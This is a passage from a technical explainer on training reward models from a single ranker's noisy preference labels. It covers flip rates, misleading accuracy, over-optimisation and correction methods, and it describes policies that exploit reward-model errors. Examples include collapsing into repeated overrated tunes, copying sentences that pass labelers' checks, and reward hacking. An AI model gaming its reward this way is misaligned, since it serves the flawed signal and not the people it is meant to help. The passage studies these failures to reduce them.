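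Other estimates are just as rough. Rajaram and colleagues cite 5–38% as the range of realistic error rates, and support it with a disagreement rate of about 25% between labelers. But labelers can disagree because their tastes differ as well as because they make errors, so disagreement between them can't establish a flip rate either. A few hundred repeated judgements from a particular ranker would be more informative about that person than any of these figures.

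### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

The held-out labels that engineers use to test a reward model contain flips too. If a model picks the answer that the ranker truly prefers 90% of the time, and 20% of the test labels are flipped independently of the model's mistakes, it scores

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

A reward model's measured accuracy includes cases where the model and the test label are both wrong and so agree. If 20% of the test labels were flipped, a perfect model would score 80%. An engineer who sees a score of 74% can't work out the model's true accuracy without knowing the flip rate, because a model that is right 80% of the time gets that score when 10% of the labels are flipped, and so does a perfect model when 26% are.

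Flipped test labels also make good and bad reward models look more alike. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 71%. On 1,000 test pairs, each score has a 95% margin of error of nearly three points, so the better model could score lower.

Wu's experiment also shows that accuracy can stay nearly constant while the margins between rewards collapse, because accuracy counts only which answer has the higher reward. This matters because the next stage of training uses the margins. Wu found that a statistical comparison with the original model detected the damage every time when 20% of labels were swapped, and in 64% of cases when 10% were swapped. But a team whose data was noisy from the start has no clean model to compare with.

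When errors follow a pattern, an engineer who chooses between reward models by held-out accuracy can pick the worse one. On the history pairs where the chemist is wrong 60% of the time, a reward model that always picked the answer the chemist would prefer after careful checking would score 40%. One that had learned to prefer the confident writing that misleads the chemist would score 60%.

Held-out accuracy can rank reward models in the wrong order when a labeler's taste differs from that of most readers. A model that has learned Ruth's preferences perfectly predicts 100% of her held-out labels but agrees with most readers on only 70% of pairs. Leo's labels are wrong 30% of the time because of random slips. With enough of them, a model could learn the usual preference exactly, yet it would still predict only 70% of his held-out labels. For a product meant for the general public, Leo's model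 is better by 30 points, even though its held-out accuracy is 30 points lower.

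## What happens when a model is optimised against the resulting reward

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model judges typical answers. Engineers then use the model to find answers with unusually high rewards, either by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, or by training a policy to write such answers. An answer can get a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The answers with the highest rewards are therefore overrated on average, even if the reward model's errors cancel out across all answers.

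### Choosing the best of sixteen speeches

Suppose a language model writes sixteen retirement speeches and an engineer keeps the one with the highest reward. Each speech's reward is its true quality, meaning what readers in general would think of it after careful reading, plus an error:

$$r = q + \varepsilon$$

If quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the rewards have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning speech has an average reward of about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

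The speech with the highest reward scores 2.5 points above the average speech but is only about 1.25 points better, because quality and error vary equally and on average each supplies half of the difference. An engineer who could see true quality would have found a speech 1.77 points above average, so choosing by reward achieves about 70% of the possible improvement.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In this example, the ideal policy for a penalty of strength $\beta$ raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average error by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward rises by 4 points, but quality rises by only 2.

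The reward model gives the same speech the same reward every time, so its error repeats, and a policy that happens to produce an overrated kind of speech can keep producing it.

If randomly flipped rankings shrink every difference in reward between answers by the same factor, the highest-scoring of sixteen answers stays the same. In reinforcement learning, smaller differences make the penalty for moving away from the starting model relatively stronger. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1, which would undo the shrinkage but also enlarge the remaining errors.

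### Who gains from the error

Part of the error may be the ranker's taste, which the reward model has learned correctly. The rest is random error from slips and from having too few labels. The table shows how much the ranker and other readers value the best of the sixteen speeches, assuming the other readers' tastes are unrelated to the ranker's.

| Share of the error's variance due to taste | Reward | Value to the ranker | Value to other readers |
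|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half | 2.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| All | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Random error in the rankings benefits no one, and the ranker's personal taste benefits only the ranker, who is therefore a poor judge of how well the finished policy serves other people. In the bottom row, the ranker would find the speech as good as its reward suggests, while other readers would find it half as good. For a reward model made for one user, only the random error is a loss.

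Optimisation can also turn an occasional difference in taste into a constant one. Ruth, who dislikes sentiment, disagrees with most readers on 30% of pairs. A policy optimised heavily against a reward model fitted to her rankings might remove sentiment from every speech it writes.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In the example so far, choosing from more speeches always gives a better winner, though with diminishing returns. In practice, quality often rises for a while and then falls as the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and a few badly overrated answers are enough to cause it.

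Suppose one speech in 1,000 thanks the audience over and over. These speeches are on average 2 points worse than the others, but the reward model mistakenly gives them 10 extra points.

| Speeches to choose from | Chance that at least one is repetitive | Winner's true quality if none could be | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
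| 1,024 | 64% | 2.3 | −0.3 |

The highest-scoring speech out of 1,024 is on average worse than one picked at random. This problem would barely lower held-out accuracy, because only about one random pair in 500 contains a repetitive speech. Someone who ranked 1,000 sets of four would see about four repetitive speeches, so a few ranking mistakes could determine how the reward model scores them.

### Experiments with noisy labels

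In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how label errors affect the final policy. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used them to label pairs of summaries and of chatbot replies. They then corrupted up to 50% of the labels and trained a smaller language model on the pairs with direct preference optimization. They measured its win rate, which is how often its answer scored higher than the starting model's.

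Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half at 50%.

That pattern makes sense because random flips at a rate of $e$ leave a fraction $1-2e$ of the original signal. Going from 0% to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes everything that was left. The three-day retest suggested that one person's flip rate is between 20% and 32%, mostly in the range where the win rate falls slowly.

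Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar harm: flips equally likely on every pair, flips more likely on near ties, and random errors added to each answer's score. But none of the three favoured a particular kind of answer, unlike a ranker's liking for long answers, which a policy can learn to satisfy. The method also doesn't train a separate reward model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a policy that learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse.

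Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *AlpacaFarm*. They collected labels on pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions from three sources: 16 crowdworkers; a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from language models, with 25% of its labels flipped; and a single GPT-4 prompt whose judgements were fairly consistent. They trained reward models on the labels, then optimised against those reward models with increasing strength.

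With labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy pool, the win rate against a reference model from OpenAI rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With labels from the single GPT-4 annotator, the win rate didn't fall. Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels partly cause the fall by making the reward model less accurate. One crowdworker's label differed from a majority of three 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. In a further test, label noise alone also seemed to produce over-optimisation, though the effect was strongest with both the noise and the 13 annotators.

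The size of the dataset probably mattered too. At a flip rate of 25%, measuring a near tie with the same precision takes about four times as many labels, so 10,000 noisy labels are about as informative as 2,500 clean ones. The same noise might have done less harm in a larger dataset.

The comparison has a weakness, though. Each policy's judge was the same kind of annotator that had supplied its labels. GPT-4 judged the policy trained on GPT-4's labels, so any peculiar taste it had would have counted as quality, just as Ruth would approve of a policy trained on her own rankings. Dubois and colleagues also had people judge several of the policies:

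| Source of the training labels | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

Training on one consistent annotator's labels therefore produced a policy that people preferred to the starting model, while training on the noisy pool's labels produced no improvement. But the crowdworkers' labels worked best, even though they varied far more than GPT-4's. Consistency wasn't all that mattered, presumably because the crowdworkers' tastes were closer to those of the human judges.

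Optimisation also made answers much longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 when choosing the best of sixteen and 637 after reinforcement learning. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, probably by mistake.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model listed them in one sentence, while the trained policy wrote a short explanation of each. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators tended to prefer longer answers.

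Some researchers have tried to limit over-optimisation by training several reward models and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this helped with both 25% and 35% label noise. In a long reinforcement learning run with 25% noise, the results stayed close to their best. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single reward model with three output layers worked about as well as three separate models.

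Combining reward models can cancel only the errors they don't share. Suppose that in the sixteen-speech example, half of the error variance is shared by all the models and the rest is specific to each. Averaging five models raises the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 1.40, and averaging more can't raise it above 1.44. Models trained on the same person's rankings will all learn that person's taste, so combining them won't remove it.

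In a 2026 test, Pan and colleagues flipped labels in a safety dataset, fitted reward models to the altered data and trained policies against them. An AI judge then scored the policies' answers for safety on three benchmarks. With ordinary reward modelling, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.727, 0.217 and 0.658. With their method, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar answers, it scored 0.745, 0.268 and 0.684. The gains were smaller with LLaMA2-7B.

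Pan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. But a less accurate reward model could lower the scores without any exploitation, by giving poorer guidance. They also didn't compare these policies with one trained on the original labels, so the result doesn't show how much the flips reduced safety.

### Summaries that copied whole sentences

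Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 human choices and called the resulting models "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, although nothing in their design encouraged copying.

The labelers preferred the policy's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the source, which beat the policy on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

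Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. The starting model sometimes copied, and what it copied was accurate, so training reinforced copying. If so, the labelers need not have made any errors. The policy's summaries were accurate for 26 of 30 posts and 29 of 30 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

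However, that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The paper's second explanation is that some labelers may have only checked for copying. If so, the labels rewarded summaries that passed this check, and the policy learned to pass it. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The policy copied selectively. When a Reddit post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello", the policy copied the first three words only 0.2% of the time, compared with 28% for all posts. The starting model also skipped greetings, so the policy may not have learned to skip them from the labelers.

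Asking the same labelers to evaluate the policy couldn't reveal a shortcut that they all used. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such a test shows only that the policy has satisfied the labelers, who may not have judged what the researchers cared about. Many labelers contributed in this case, but if a single ranker takes a shortcut, no other rankings dilute its effect.

In the same project, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward in the task of writing cheerful continuations, but the policy still had to stay close to natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A reward model trained on reversed rankings could have the same effect on a policy.

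### One listener and 7,429 pairs of tunes

Gwern Branwen, a writer who runs his own AI experiments, tried the method with himself as the only rater. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes his attempt, from November 2019 to January 2020, to improve a small GPT-2 model that wrote folk tunes in a text notation. He adapted the code that Ziegler and colleagues had released, and went through about 23 rounds of training the model and rating its tunes.

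Branwen listened to roughly ten seconds of each tune in a pair and chose the better one. He recorded 7,429 comparisons in more than 40 hours, somewhat more than the number of pairs he judged, because he entered every tie twice, once with each tune as the winner. He could judge about 200 pairs in an hour-long session before he was exhausted. At first he tried to do other things while listening, but even reading made him forget the first tune before the second had finished.

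Training kept collapsing. The policy would settle on a pattern that the reward model overrated, often the same few notes repeated to the end, and write little else. Branwen would rate these tunes as bad and retrain the reward model, and the next run would collapse into a different pattern. He wrote rules that automatically failed tunes with known bad patterns and strengthened the penalty for diverging from the starting model, but the collapses continued.

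Branwen stopped the final run before it could collapse and compared its tunes with those of the untuned model, without knowing which was which. He preferred the tuned model in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (the page lists 46%). The 95% interval is about 38% to 51%, so the tuned model may have been no worse, but there is no sign of an improvement. He also used different sampling settings for the two models, which could have favoured either one.

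He mainly suspected that he had too few ratings, since some of Ziegler's tasks had used 60,000. But Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 choices to make story continuations more cheerful, and labelers then preferred the trained model 88% of the time. Cheerfulness is probably much easier to learn than musical quality, so his 7,429 pairs could still have been too few.

Branwen also regretted comparing tunes that had nothing in common. Ziegler's labelers compared continuations of the same opening, which makes it easier for a reward model to learn which difference decided the choice. Branwen also hadn't searched systematically for good training settings. About 18,000 of his 25,508 labels came from the automatic rules, so the reward model may have learned to detect broken notation instead of good music. Finally, he blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm, which can earn a high reward by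 repeating a single overrated tune.

His own rating errors may have contributed, but he didn't report how often he would have repeated a choice. If his flip rate was 20%, his labels on near ties carried only about as much information as 2,700 error-free ones. He also compared pairs, so the experiment doesn't test how the linked errors in a ranking of four affect a policy. The failure has many other possible causes, so the experiment doesn't show that an unreliable ranker was responsible.

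Unusual taste is an unlikely explanation, however. Branwen both supplied the ratings and judged the result, so if the reward model had learned a peculiar preference from him, he should have liked the tuned model more.

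## Ways to reduce or correct the errors of a single ranker

Branwen could have roughly measured his own slips by judging 84 of his old pairs again, which would have taken about 25 minutes at his usual pace. Repeats measure only slips, though. Clearer criteria may help if a ranker's standard shifts from prompt to prompt, and detecting an unusual taste requires somebody else to rank the same answers.

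### Measuring and preventing slips

To measure slips, a team puts some old prompts back into the ranker's ordinary work a few weeks later, without marking them as repeats and with the answers in a new order. If the true repeat agreement is 70%, the standard error from $n$ independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

which comes to 5 percentage points for 84 pairs. The 95% interval then runs from about 60% to 80%. If all pairs are equally error-prone, that puts the flip rate between 11% and 28%.

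Fourteen repeated rankings of four answers contain 84 pairs, but with the design effect of 2.5 from the earlier example, the team would need 35 repeated rankings. That is still a tiny part of a project with 10,000 rankings.

Many teams instead check rankers against answers that experts have chosen. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that this works poorly for preference data, because people with different tastes have no common true label. It proposes checking annotators against their own earlier labels. Ruth and Leo each match the usual preference 70% of the time, so a team can't distinguish them by checking against expert answers. But Ruth matches her own earlier labels 100% of the time, and Leo matches his 58% of the time. For rankings, the team can have a person rank the same answers again and count how many of the six pairs stay in the same order.

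The same paper studies how to tie annotators' pay to such checks. A team that did this would also need other checks, because an annotator who always ranks the longest answer first would score 100% on these.

The team should also shuffle the answers for every prompt. If agreement on the repeats falls late in the day, shorter sessions may help.

Allowing ties removes some random choices from the data. In MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, about 26% of annotations are ties. If those annotators had been forced to pick a winner and had chosen at random, about 13% of all labels would have contradicted whatever slight preference they had. Recording how strong each preference is also helps, since Afsharrad and colleagues found that one-step errors on a graded scale did little harm.

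### Keeping to one standard

A ranker can score each quality of an answer before deciding on an order. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, tested this with 200 pairs of answers to creative-writing prompts, split at random into two groups. In one group, three annotators chose the better answer directly. In the other, they first scored five qualities: how well the answer met the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic. Quan reports that the scoring step raised agreement by 5 percentage points and slowed the work by only about 10%, because annotators spent most of their time reading.

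If the 5-point gain comes from this experiment, which had about 100 pairs in each group, the margin of error is roughly 9 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Quan also measured agreement between people, which doesn't show whether any one person became more consistent.

Quan's annotators agreed more about the separate qualities than about which answer was better overall. But in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring student answers in economics and medicine, raters often agreed more on the overall assessment than on individual criteria, possibly because errors on separate criteria partly cancel in an overall judgement. So there is no firm evidence yet that scoring qualities separately makes people agree more.

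A better reason to collect separate scores is that the team can then choose the weights. Ana and Tom gave four essays identical marks but ranked them in opposite orders. An engineer who had Tom's marks could apply Ana's weights to every prompt, but couldn't do so with only Tom's order. This works only if Tom marks honestly. He may instead decide which essay he likes and then give it higher marks on everything.

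*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that the weight given to each criterion matters more than the list of criteria. An AI judge predicted participants' strong preferences 58.1% of the time without criteria and 59.6% with them. A simple regression that learned from participants' choices how much to weight each of twelve features reached 72.8%. The two largest weights favoured answers with more headings and greater length, a habit that a team might want to remove.

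### More votes or more pairs

Suppose a ranker with a 20% flip rate has time for 30,000 judgements. The ranker can judge 30,000 pairs once, or judge 10,000 pairs three times and let the majority decide. A majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

That halves the error rate, but it uses three judgements per label. By the $(1-2e)^2$ rule from earlier, a single vote near a tie carries 0.36 times as much information as an error-free label. The majority label carries 0.63 times as much, or 0.21 per vote.

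| | 30,000 pairs, one vote each | 10,000 pairs, three votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20% | 10.4% |
| Information per vote, small margins | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Worth in error-free labels | 10,800 | about 6,300 |
| Largest margin the reward model can fit | 1.39 | 2.15 |

For small margins, spreading the votes over more pairs is better at any flip rate below 50%. Keeping the counts, so that a 3–0 vote weighs more than a 2–1 vote, only raises the figure for triple votes from 0.21 to 0.22. For large margins, the two designs are almost equal. At a true margin of 4, an engineer who knows the flip rate and corrects for it gets 0.038 per vote from single votes and 0.035 from triple votes. An engineer who doesn't correct for errors might still prefer triple votes at large margins, because they shrink those margins less.

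The calculation assumes that new prompts and answers cost almost nothing. If preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as judging one, three votes are better value. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a ranker misreads a technical answer the same way each time, voting three times doesn't correct the error, so repeated votes are worth even less than calculated.

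Repeated votes are more useful in the test set. A perfect reward model scores almost 90% against majority votes, instead of 80% against single votes, so good and bad models are easier to tell apart.

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) tested a similar choice for search systems. With a fixed number of labels, marking one relevant passage for every query gave better results at the top of the list than marking four for a quarter of the queries. The parallel is loose because the extra labels marked different passages rather than giving second opinions on the same one.

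The calculation above covers only random errors. Extra pairs add little if they share a bias or repeat what the model has already learned. This may be why adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set in *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced almost no gain. In the same project, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. At the project's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per human-labelled pair, 30,000 judgements would cost $3,000 to $21,000.

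### What a second person can reveal

Collecting repeated votes or labeling more pairs doesn't change a ranker's taste. If Leo votes three times on each pair, his labels match the usual preference 78.4% of the time instead of 70%. Ruth would cast the same vote all three times, so her labels would still match it 70% of the time. Giving her more pairs wouldn't change that rate either.

A second person who ranks a small random sample of the same answers can bring a difference in taste to light. Let $a$ be each person's repeat agreement and $b$ the agreement between them. If slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, their settled preferences match on a share of pairs equal to

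$$s = \frac{a+b-1}{2a-1}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 70%, $s$ is 100%, and all the disagreement comes from slips. If $a$ is still 70% but $b$ is 62%, $s$ is 80%, so the two people would disagree on one pair in five even if neither made any slips.

The 80% estimate has a margin of error of about 30 points when each agreement rate is based on 84 independent pairs. Narrowing that margin to 10 points would take about 750 pairs per rate. A small overlap can therefore reveal only a large difference in taste.

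The team may learn more from reading the disputed pairs than from the percentage. If the second person keeps ranking sentimental speeches higher, a couple of dozen rankings could be enough to make the pattern obvious, and the team can ask both people for their reasons. Sometimes the cause will be a vague instruction. Some disagreement is normal even among careful people, as Ziegler and his co-authors found when they judged their own tasks. Comparing the two people's rankings also can't reveal a taste they share, so the second person should be more like the model's future users than like the first ranker's friends.

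### Correcting for errors during training

Engineers can also change how training uses the labels they already have. Each method relies on an assumption about which labels are wrong.

The simplest way to reduce a single ranker's errors is to drop slight preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 clear preferences out of 673. If errors are equally likely within each group, the retest suggests that a slight preference carries a bit over a third as much information as a clear one. But there were more slight preferences, so by this rough estimate, dropping them discarded about a third of the information in the labels. Dropping slight preferences also removes the pairs that show how the ranker decides between answers of similar quality.

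**Soft labels** give the recorded winner a target probability below 100% in training. A target of 80% keeps the fitted margin between the two answers' rewards to about 1.39. The right probability for each pair is hard to find.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used an AI model to estimate how contested each pair was. They drew ten votes per pair from Llama-3 70B and calculated

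$$m = \frac{|\text{votes for the first answer} - 5|}{5}$$

so that a unanimous vote gives 1, an 8–2 vote 0.6 and an even split 0. They then trained the reward model with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

which asks for a wider gap on pairs where the votes agree. On 106 test prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of how a crowd would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 prompts with one correct answer it stayed at 0.80.

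The method doesn't correct the ranker's mistakes, because $m$ doesn't depend on which answer the AI votes favour. If the ranker picks speech A by mistake and all ten AI votes go to B, the loss pushes A's reward up even harder. Padmakumar and colleagues also acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences.

**A known flip rate.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loss for direct preference optimization that subtracts the expected effect of flips. If $\epsilon$ is the flip rate and $L(y_w,y_l)$ the ordinary loss, the corrected loss is

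$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\epsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on error-free labels. The same correction works for a Bradley–Terry reward model. In the earlier example, a ranker truly preferred plain endings in 90% of pairs, but flips reduced the share in the labels to 74%. The result depends heavily on the flip rate that the engineer assumes:

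| Assumed flip rate | Fitted margin |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 2.20 |
| 25% | 3.89 |
| 30% | No limit |

An assumed rate of 30% implies that the ranker preferred plain endings in an impossible 110% of pairs, so training keeps widening the margin. The guide suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real data, but the three-day retest pointed to 20% to 32%. A team should measure its own ranker before using the correction, and assume a low rate if unsure.

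*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a network to estimate the probability that a label was flipped, based on the prompt and the two answers. This is more realistic than using one flip rate for every pair, since rankers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. But it assumes that people's real preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that something external then corrupts the labels. One label per pair isn't enough to tell whether a surprising choice was a mistake or an unusual preference.

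**Filtering.** Pan and colleagues published a more elaborate filter in May 2026. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets with the lowest total penalty, to match labelled answers to the reward model's predictions. The penalty for a match is higher if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label contradicts the predicted score. Ordinary optimal transport has to match all the data, including the errors. At each training step, this filter matches only a share $\kappa$ of the data and drops the labels with the highest penalties.

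Researchers tested a filter that keeps a fraction $\kappa$ of the training data. They flipped labels in three datasets and measured how well the trained models predicted the original labels. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 with the filter, but the best earlier method had already reached 0.066. The best $\kappa$ was roughly one minus the flip rate, so this method also needs an estimate of the noise. At $\kappa = 0.8$, the filter leaves out a fifth of the data even if the ranker made no mistakes.

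Pan and colleagues state their main assumption, that correct labels should agree with the labels of similar answers more than wrong ones do. Suppose a ranker, Ruth, nearly always prefers plain speeches but likes a sentimental one for a colleague who is retiring because of illness. Among thousands of labels, the few for such prompts would look like mistakes, and the filter could discard them. Her general dislike of sentiment would remain in the data, because her other labels support it. If twenty people had shared the work, though, the filter might remove Ruth's labels as noise.

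Experiments rarely test whether a method treats unusual tastes properly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, flips labels uniformly at random to represent feedback that is "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips lack the pattern that subjective preferences follow, so success against them doesn't show that a method can handle such tastes.

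If a ranker has very little time, a team can train a classifier on a small set of their labels and have it label the remaining pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does this with 500 human labels and a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. In its main test, this method beat training directly on human labels until there were between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The classifier can average out some of the ranker's slips, but it applies the ranker's taste to every pair it labels.

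### An AI judge as the second ranker

An AI judge can rank every answer for far less money than a second person. How often it agrees with people depends on the task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time on 100 samples, about as often as two people agree in many studies. AI judges agreed with the experts 78–84% of the time on whether an answer met the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether the answer's execution was clear.

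Creative writing is harder for AI judges to assess. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores for human-written stories with people's scores on eleven subjective qualities. Only elaboration, which depends closely on length and detail, had a rank correlation above 0.30. In *Beyond Correctness*, the best AI judge matched people's choices on English texts 68.7% of the time. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* found that AI judges gave high scores to replies unrelated to the comedy prompt. Many of these judges are small or at least a year old, and current models may do better.

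Using several AI judges helps less than using several people, because the judges tend to make the same errors. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small judges correlated with people at 0.28 and 0.34, but with each other at 0.53. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports a similar pattern for graduate students' academic writing. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, a majority vote of three AI judges matched the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than GPT-5-Thinking alone.

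An AI judge may be most useful for choosing which pairs the ranker should reread. Suppose the ranker flips 20% of labels by mistake, and the judge matches the ranker's settled preference on 75% of pairs, independently of those mistakes. The two then disagree on 35% of pairs, and those pairs contain 75% of the ranker's mistakes. Replacing the ranker's labels with the judge's would instead raise the error rate from 20% to 25%. If the judge matches the settled preference on only 58% of pairs, the ranker has to reread 45% of pairs to find 58% of the mistakes, which is little better than choosing pairs at random.

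The team should mix in some pairs on which the judge agreed with the ranker, without telling the ranker which pairs those are. Otherwise the ranker may defer to the judge, and the rankings will reflect the judge's preferences instead of the ranker's.

### When one ranker is the right choice

One ranker is enough when a model only has to please that person, as with Ruth's private writing assistant, or when a magazine wants a model to follow its fiction editor's standard. In both cases, only the ranker's accidental mistakes and shifts in standard need correcting, and a second person's disagreement is no reason to change a label.

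*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting individual preferences. Training a separate reward model on each person's labels was a strong baseline, and methods that also learned from other people improved on it by up to 6%. One simulated user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate reward model learned this user's preferences, but a shared one predicted them poorly.

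Two of the three datasets used simulated people, who never contradict themselves, so those results don't account for ranking errors. The third came from the five busiest labelers in OpenAI's project on Reddit summaries. These labelers agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, and personal reward models did little better than a shared one.

Training a reward model on one person's preferences can also damage its existing abilities. Dong and colleagues started with a model that other researchers had trained for safety and reasoning, then trained it further on individual preferences. Its benchmark scores in those two areas fell by up to 20% with the simulated users but stayed largely stable with the Reddit labelers. The narrow training data may have contributed as much to the fall as the preferences themselves. Either way, a team that trains a reward model on one person's rankings should repeat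 its safety and reasoning tests afterwards.

One person may not supply enough rankings to train a whole reward model. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn a set of features $\phi(x,y)$ from many people's choices and then give each person $h$ a set of weights:

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot w_h$$

For a new person, training keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, so it needs few labels. With features for argument, style and correctness, a short series of rankings could distinguish Ana from Tom. The method would miss Ruth's dislike of sentiment if none of the features measured sentiment.

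General reward models are a poor substitute for a person's own rankings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that existing models fell far short of near-perfect accuracy on preferences specific to a user. Larger models weren't always better, as one 7-billion-parameter model outscored a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family on all three measures.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn each user's preferences within safety limits that apply to everyone. It concedes that the gains may not justify the cost and risk if most users are already satisfied. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past choices may overfit and exaggerate that user's extremes. It suggests adding a shared safety model to block harmful answers. Such a model could stop Ruth's assistant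 from giving dangerous advice, but it wouldn't restore any reasoning ability that the reward model had lost.
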